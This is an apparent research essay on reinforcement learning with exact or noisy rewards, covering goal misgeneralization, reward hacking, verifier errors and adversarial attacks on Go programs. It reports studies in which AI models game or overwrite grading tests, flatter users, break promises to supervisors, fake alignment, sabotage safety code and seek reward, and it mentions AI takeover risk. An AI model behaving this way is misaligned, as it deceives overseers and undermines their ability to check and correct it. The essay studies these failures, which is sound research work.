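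Other errors exaggerate what training adds. A strict answer checker can make a change in format look like a new ability. In Countdown, fewer than 3% of the starting model's outputs had the required format. Its pass@256 rose from 22.8% to 59.6% over the first 50 steps, and part of that rise may reflect learning the format. Yuan and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in a marked box anywhere in the output improved the starting model's scores on every benchmark.

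### Consequences for the claim that an exact reward is enough

The models in these experiments are small. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has kept most studies to models of up to 32 billion parameters, while the starting model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero had 671 billion. There is little evidence about the effect of size. *LUMOS* (2026) finds that RLVR's advantage over supervised fine-tuning narrows at 32 billion parameters, and interprets this as real gains in reasoning for small models and more efficient sampling for larger ones. The advantage could also narrow because larger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 can't settle the question, because the laboratories have not published how often their models would have solved the same problems before reinforcement learning.

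For the models tested, training with an exact check of final answers greatly improved single-attempt success but lost some of what the starting model could do. The KL-penalized objective does not cause this loss, because its best policy has a higher success rate than the starting model on every problem that the starting model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Actual training falls short of that policy because it uses only a few attempts per problem and changes weights that all problems share. Premise 3 therefore requires both an exact reward, which defines the right target, and a training method that reaches it.

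The losses matter most where an exact check is available when the model is in use. Someone with a proof checker can have a model make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that passes. A model with less reinforcement learning may solve more problems this way.

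## Bad behaviour learned from correct rewards

Premise 4 is that what a policy learns in training carries over to its use afterwards. Even a reward that is exact for every training prompt can't guarantee this, because it scores only the policy's behaviour on those prompts.

### Two rules with the same reward

If the task is to name the largest number in a list, and every training list happens to be in increasing order, a policy could learn either to find the largest number or to copy the last one. Both rules earn the full reward on every training list, such as 2, 5, 9. But on 3, 9, 4, copying the last number gives 4 instead of 9. The reward function would correctly mark that answer as wrong, but training never applies it to a list that is out of order.

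If every attempt at a training list follows one of these two rules, all of them score 1 and the GRPO update favors neither rule. When some attempts fail for other reasons, the update can favor the bad rule. Suppose 60% of attempts copy the last number, 20% find the largest and 20% guess wrongly. After one REINFORCE step with a learning rate of 1, the shares are about 64%, 19.7% and 16%. Finding the largest number, the rule that is always right, has become slightly less common because the update strengthened the copying rule more, as it was more common to begin with.

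*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a policy that mixes several fixed rules and learns only how often to use each. Training phases out rules that earn less than the maximum reward. Among the rules that earn the maximum, it increases the use of those that were more common at the start relative to the others.

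Including a few unsorted lists in training may not help. If the last number is the wrong answer for one training list in a thousand, copying it still earns 0.999 on average. A policy that always copies also fails all eight attempts at an unsorted list, so GRPO learns nothing from the only lists that could correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly proves that training that gets close to the highest possible average reward can still produce a policy with the wrong goal, if the situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough.

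### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy trained with a correct reward stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, the only way to score. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

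Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes one that trained on 100,000 levels and got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

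"Run right" is only a guess about what the agent had learned, since an agent that had learned "run to the end wall" would look the same. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to tell the two apart. In all 114 tests where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But PPO also trains a second network to predict reward, and that network gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two networks had trained together on the same correct reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

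In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Here the training reward did not determine which choice was right, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues used these cases to argue more generally that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal. If two settings of a network's weights both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere, the reward does not determine which one training produces. That depends on which is easier for the network to learn and on chance, including its random starting weights. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only where the model can do the intended task in the new situation, or could with a little tuning.

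One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. The difference matters because an agent that competently pursues the wrong aim can score much lower than one that does nothing useful, which scores around zero.

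A policy can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

### Language models that learn to answer "A"

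Recent experiments reproduce the coin result in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school-level word problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They used GRPO to train models from three families on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, and every reward was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

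Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy under the same training. They could presumably solve these problems reliably from the start, so the shortcut could add little to their reward, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

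Some models still worked out the right number but chose A regardless of it. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language-model judge found this in 66% of the test answers, while simply comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct one gave 19%. Both rates were a few percent or less after training with shuffled options.

The habit also spread to other questions. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The model picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, which shows that the model had learned to prefer a position rather than harm. This result comes from a single prompt.

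Barzdukas and colleagues built a more extreme case. They first fine-tuned a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone, with a correct reward, then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on B from 40% to zero, even though the questions under the two labels were identical. Accuracy on B fell because training had made the model almost always answer as Alice, who refuses B questions. Because the researchers planted both characters, the experiment shows that correct rewards can have this effect, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

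### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

AlphaZero's success at Go is among the best evidence for the argument, but programs trained the same way have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself with an exact signal for winning. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and in the game it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

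The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 simulated continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million continuations, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

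This is a failure of skill rather than goal misgeneralization, since nothing suggests that KataGo had learned a goal other than winning. It misjudged a kind of position that it had not learned to handle in training, where it played only against copies of itself.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one defended version. But after further training against defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that same version searching 4,096 continuations.

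Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three broader defenses. The first was more of KataGo's own training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. New attackers beat them all:

| Defense | Continuations searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
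|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attacker in the table used a new trick, and the others used variations on the ring. The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 continuations. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack. But the defenders failed to learn the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily. Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only copies of itself and has little incentive to explore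 positions that both players misjudge.

### A reward hacker trained on correct answers

The failures so far all appeared in situations that training left out. But in a 2025 experiment, training made a model cheat more on the same kind of task it had trained on, even though every answer in its training data was honest. A later paper by the same team, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, calls the result "a reward hacker despite perfect labeling".

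The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by handling the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They generated answers by instructing the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. For the training data, they drew ten answers per problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and used a language-model judge to filter out any remaining hacks. They also searched the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and its program.

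They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples but left out the instruction that encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. Hacking fell when they trained the model on the same examples with the instruction included. When they trained other OpenAI models without the instruction, hacking rose for GPT-4o and fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked at high rates before training. But for every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

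The researchers attribute the bad behaviour to reasoning that sometimes considered cheating, even though the programs themselves did not cheat. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers. The model planned in its reasoning to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy an incorrect test, but then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples teaches a model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to.

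Readers disputed how surprising this was. One asked for a random sample of the reasoning, saying the result would be only slightly surprising if all of it looked suspicious. Of ten random examples, the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Over the whole dataset, 50% of the reasoning mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Another reader suspected the filter, because it lets through answers that talk about cheating without doing it. On a problem that is hard to cheat on, such an answer shows about as much inclination to hack as any answer can. The researchers replied that with ten answers per problem, they could often find an honest one even where hacking was common. A third reader expected most of the effect to vanish if the model trained on the programs alone. The researchers agreed that this test would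 be valuable. It would also be the most direct check of their explanation.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs, not reinforcement learning. The model learned to copy whole answers, and nothing pushed it away from hacks. The model also wrote the answers under one prompt and was trained on them under another, which does not normally happen in reinforcement learning. Hacking fell in the version that kept the same prompt. That version is closer to reinforcement learning with an exact reward, because the model learned from its own successes under the prompt that produced them. The researchers said that their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

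The result still points to a gap in rewards that score only the final answer. Basic GRPO credits whole attempts. If honest attempts often include reasoning about how to cheat, an exact reward for the answer will reinforce that reasoning, though the lower reward for attempts that go on to cheat will discourage it. The 146 fine-tuning examples can't show which effect would be stronger.

The team later reversed the method by generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and training models on those answers under prompts that permit it. According to *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, this kept models from learning to write special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwrite their grading functions, or flatter users. The prompts used to generate an answer and to train on it can therefore change what a model learns even when the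 reward stays the same.

### What a trained policy pursues

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who advised on the perfect-labels experiment, saw its result as support for a 2022 argument that "reward is not the optimization target". In training algorithms such as PPO, reward is a number that determines how the weights change. It strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded output, but it need not make the policy want reward. An agent rewarded for putting trash away may learn to do so without taking any interest in the button that delivers the reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people try to have as many children as they can.

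One critic objected that this ignores systems that plan. With enough search, the critic argued, AlphaZero would reach the real end of every game and choose whatever wins, so the network only saves time. Go programs also give up territory when ahead to make a win more certain, which fits the reward they trained on and not a cruder goal such as capturing stones. Turner replied that the search relies on a learned estimate of who is winning, so the system as a whole does not directly optimize the reward. KataGo's defeats support Turner's reply for any realistic amount of search, since even searching 10 million continuations per move often failed to correct the network's mistake. The critic is right about unlimited search, but no program can achieve that in Go.

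Another reader pointed out that the perfect-labels experiment tests only part of Turner's claim. Training on written reasoning clearly makes similar reasoning more likely. Turner's broader claim is that training also strengthens the hidden computation that produced the text. But an update makes the text more likely through whatever change in the weights is easiest, and that change may strengthen a different computation.

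The opposing view is that capable models will come to seek reward as such. A model that knows it is in training can work out what its grader rewards, and acting on that scores well on almost every task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested for this. A model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader act alike whenever both call for the same behavior, so observing normal behavior isn't enough to tell them apart. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the second copy's implied the reverse. If the first copy then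 puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second, the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool that it then needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, the tendency to choose what the grader favours also rose during the run. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership and did not mention the grader, the difference changed comparatively little.

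This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks will be rewarded, but weaker evidence that exact rewards do this, because the study does not separate the effects of correct and mistaken grades in o3's training. Mistaken grades may matter a lot, since an open-weight model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as responsive to the grader as the original.

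The result is compatible with Turner's account of how training works. If reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and one of those computations is working out what the grader will reward, then reward will strengthen that too. But the result is evidence against expecting that models will not come to pursue reward in practice. How often they do depends on whether they can model their grader, an ability that improves as models become more capable.

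### Wider training

Training on more varied situations is a remedy that works well in simple cases. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collect apples and use shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but one trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as one trained on the full 200 steps. Developers train language models on far more varied tasks than these, so one could expect such failures to shrink as training grows.

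A designer can also search for training situations that expose a wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an adversary picks the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If a mouse in a maze has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary moves the cheese. The paper proves that a policy that comes close to the best result against such an adversary cannot have this kind of wrong goal. Practical versions of the method do better than random variation but do not always find such a policy.

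More varied training may still not be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In Go, each defense worked against the attacks used in its training but failed against variations that look nearly the same to a person. Mishra and colleagues trained their "always A" models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. A developer who tested only mathematics could miss the remaining bias.

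A designer cannot always write the training cases that would expose a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to predict whether code is correct. Even if its training labels are always correct, the model may learn to report what a human engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two answers differ only on code that fools the engineer. To include such code in training with the right label, the designer needs a more reliable check than the engineer's judgment, such as a formal proof or a test that finds the bug.

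Reward-seeking is harder still to remove this way, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward on every new training task, however unusual. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) says that even with a perfect grader, the model could misgeneralize where it isn't graded or where grading no longer influences it. Training can include tasks where the model wrongly believes that nobody is grading it, and penalize bad behaviour there. This works only if the model cannot tell those tasks from real use.

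## How much error a reward can carry

The coin and Go experiments showed that a policy can go wrong even when every reward it received was correct. A policy can also improve a great deal on rewards that are often wrong, so premise 1 is stronger than training requires. How much reward errors harm training depends partly on how often the verifier makes them, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

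### Two error rates in one number

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. The simplest theory of noisy rewards combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of right ones, a right output earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. J is the difference, 0.6. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

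In the group of eight attempts with two correct, an exact reward put right attempts 0.75 above the mean and wrong ones 0.25 below. With the noisy verifier, the mean happens to be 0.25 again (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1), but right attempts are on average 0.45 above it and wrong ones 0.15 below. Both distances are multiplied by J, which is 0.6 here, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by the same proportion. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size again, but not the direction.

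Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the whole course of training. In their simplest case, p is the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and under an idealized GRPO without a KL penalty it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the measured reward. If J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns. At zero it only drifts, and below zero p rises toward 1 and performance collapses. Noise that leaves J positive changes the speed of learning and not its destination, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 costs roughly twice as many steps.

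They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the tests. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after two passes over the training problems:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved at first attempt |
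|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction in every row. The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because GRPO gives rewarded attempts larger advantages when rewards are rare, and a verifier whose only errors are rejecting right attempts makes rewards rare. With groups of eight and a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 if the verifier errs only by rejecting right attempts, and by about 0.60 if it errs only by accepting wrong ones.

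None of the noisy runs had caught up when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that they eventually would have. With a KL penalty, they would not catch up even in theory, because the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). For a starting model that is right 10% of the time and a β of 0.5, lowering J from 1 to 0.6 lowers the best achievable accuracy from 45% to 27%. With a β of 0.1, the best achievable accuracy at a J of 0.6 is still about 98%.

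### Which way verifiers err

Checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, such checkers were almost always correct when they accepted a mathematics answer, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right ones on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

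Much of this is due to notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several configurations of common mathematics checkers on provably equivalent rewrites of the correct answer. The share accepted varied by 41 percentage points between configurations. One rejected half of the rewrites that changed only the white space, while another rejected 4.4% of these but 35.1% of rewritten square roots. The paper also found a checker that wrongly accepts answers off by one when the correct number is large.

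Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests for Codex's 164 problems 80-fold, the largest drops in measured pass rates were 19% to 29%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites Rajan's audit of two collections of software repair tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a patch known to be wrong. Those rates came from an attacker making repeated attempts, and a single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks in one collection. Tests written by a language model made the opposite error in the same audit, where 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

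Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too much, with exceptions. The rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for three verifiers on mathematics give these values of J:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

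The comparison is rough because the reward model's figures come from a different set of answers, including artificially corrupted ones. All three values are well above zero, so according to the theory, a policy should learn from any of these verifiers. But these rates are for ordinary answers. When researchers submitted responses containing only a symbol or a stock phrase, one 70-billion-parameter judge accepted 80.6% of them on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%.

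### Training with random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, the verifier sometimes inverted the results for a whole group of attempts. Without this noise, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 other problems. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since at 20% the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

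Inverting every reward in a group flips the sign of every advantage. In the group of eight with two correct attempts, the correct ones would get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. If this happens 30% of the time, the average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its correct value, which is also the value of J. The harmful updates cancel some of the helpful ones, but the average update is still in the right direction.

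Errors in individual attempts do more damage than errors that affect whole groups, because they scramble the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though this figure comes from only two runs. Inverting 30% of whole groups had caused a smaller loss, even though J was 0.4 in that test and 0.8 in this one. J is therefore not the only thing that matters, which is consistent with the theory because the theory describes averages, while GRPO normalizes each group separately.

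Tolerance for reward errors varied widely in other experiments. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning. Another study, which used a KL penalty, no clipping and a fixed training budget, found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

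Real verifiers often repeat the same error on the same problem, but these non-random errors can still be fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which leaky programming tests, which accepted some wrong solutions, raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy had evidently not learned to exploit them.

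### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output. They chose long sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check them exactly. They then built specific faults into the verifier and trained two models for 500 steps with each. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums, measured with the exact check:

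| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a stock opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
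| Accepts anything containing a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and a faulty format rule did little harm in most cases, but some false positives did a great deal, and one destroyed the skill entirely. The last two rows have the same kind of fault and differ only in which word is rewarded. Models rewarded for the opening word put it at the start of an otherwise normal calculation, while those rewarded for the programming word began to write something that looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result.

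A high J doesn't rule this out. Suppose a policy works out the sum in 95% of its attempts and is right in 20% of those, while the other 5% contain the trigger and are always wrong. The verifier accepts only the wrong answers that contain the trigger, which are 6% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.94. But an attempt that works out the sum earns an average reward of 0.2, and one with the trigger always earns 1, so training can make the trigger more common. As it spreads, the false-positive rate climbs toward 100% and J falls toward zero.

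Egashira and colleagues predicted the outcome using what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the exact reward, of outputs that contain the trigger. It is positive if such outputs are right more often than others. They trained one model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau, in which every answer earns the reward before the model has finished learning. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared. One run, whose trigger appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs, ended with 2% accuracy. Another, whose trigger appeared in 5.9%, ended with 89%, although the two triggers had almost the same conditional advantage. A developer could hardly have distinguished these two runs by measuring the verifier's error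 rate.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can train a less accurate model. When a verifier accepted approximate answers both above and below the correct one, the model's accuracy plateaued. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors, but the model's accuracy ended up lower, apparently because the reward now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly every answer the Qwen model gave. The model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. A policy earns more reward by avoiding false negatives, and it can usually do so without giving up right answers. It can't avoid them when the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, including the right ones.

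These faults were artificial, but training against real judges has failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock phrase the judge accepted. In another study, 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into answers with no content. But an error in the reward does harm only if the policy's outputs trigger it. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming word during training, so the word did it no harm.

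### Why random rewards sometimes help

A reward decided by a coin toss has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. But in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards often brought no gain.

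Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a clipping band of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.010 to 0.012 if the token is rare. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Anything that strengthens this habit, including random updates, will improve accuracy if the habit happens to help.

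Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that the model had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a benchmark released later. When the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat template, since it had scored better without the template before training.

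Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and accuracy often rose when they switched it off. Random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They propose that strong models benefit because most of their attempts are right, so random rewards do less damage. In their formula, the average damage equals the entire advantage that exact rewards would have given the right answers, so those answers end up with an average advantage of zero. The formula can therefore explain why a strong model suffers less disruption, but not why it improves.

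More recent evidence suggests that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training had moved to more specialized data. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The problems were synthetic, so memorized answers cannot fully explain the result. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, and stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and training on random rewards will produce some good runs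 by luck.

Rewards still matter, because random rewards can only bring out a skill that a model already has but seldom uses, as a change of prompt can. They contain no information that could teach it anything else. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%, so a model's score before training is a poor guide to how much training will improve it. A study that reports gains for Qwen2.5-Math on an old benchmark has not shown that its reward was any good unless it also reports the result of training with a random reward. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their survey use a Qwen model.

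### Reward hacking in production training

An exploitable error in a toy verifier ruins a toy skill, but in real training environments such an error can also lead to bad behavior beyond the task. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew to be vulnerable. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of tests.

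Safety training on chat-style prompts then restored good behavior in conversation but not in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider effects, although the model still cheated. This resembles the recontextualization experiments, where the training prompt also changed what the model learned from the same outputs. The study shows that reward hacking can spread into other misconduct. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks vulnerable to cheating.

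Newer evidence comes mostly from tests of finished models. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluation of 13 frontier models on tasks that use software tools, in which the models exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Rajan audited 134 public submissions to a software benchmark and found inflated pass rates on the tasks whose tests were easiest to fool.

Hacking can also pass from one model to another. In one experiment, researchers trained six models on another model's worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without training on those solutions, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance stopped rising. A fall in hacking during training does not prove that the problem has gone away. If a policy can modify its own verifier, its early attempts may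 fail, and it may try less often for a while before it succeeds.

Some researchers expect far worse, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, who has warned for years of a substantial risk of an AI takeover. One concern is that training rewards high scores instead of actual help, so models learn to game the grading. One reply is that developers can find and close such loopholes. When researchers hardened a set of graders for agentic tasks, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% and the models completed as many tasks as before. That result is encouraging for known loopholes, but a model could still find ones its developers have missed.

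### Repairing a faulty verifier

If the reward's errors are random and the developer knows their rates, correcting the update can undo much of the damage. With real verifiers, the gains have been modest, between 1 and 7 points in the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed. The corrections failed when the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, and nobody has tested them against errors that the policy can trigger.

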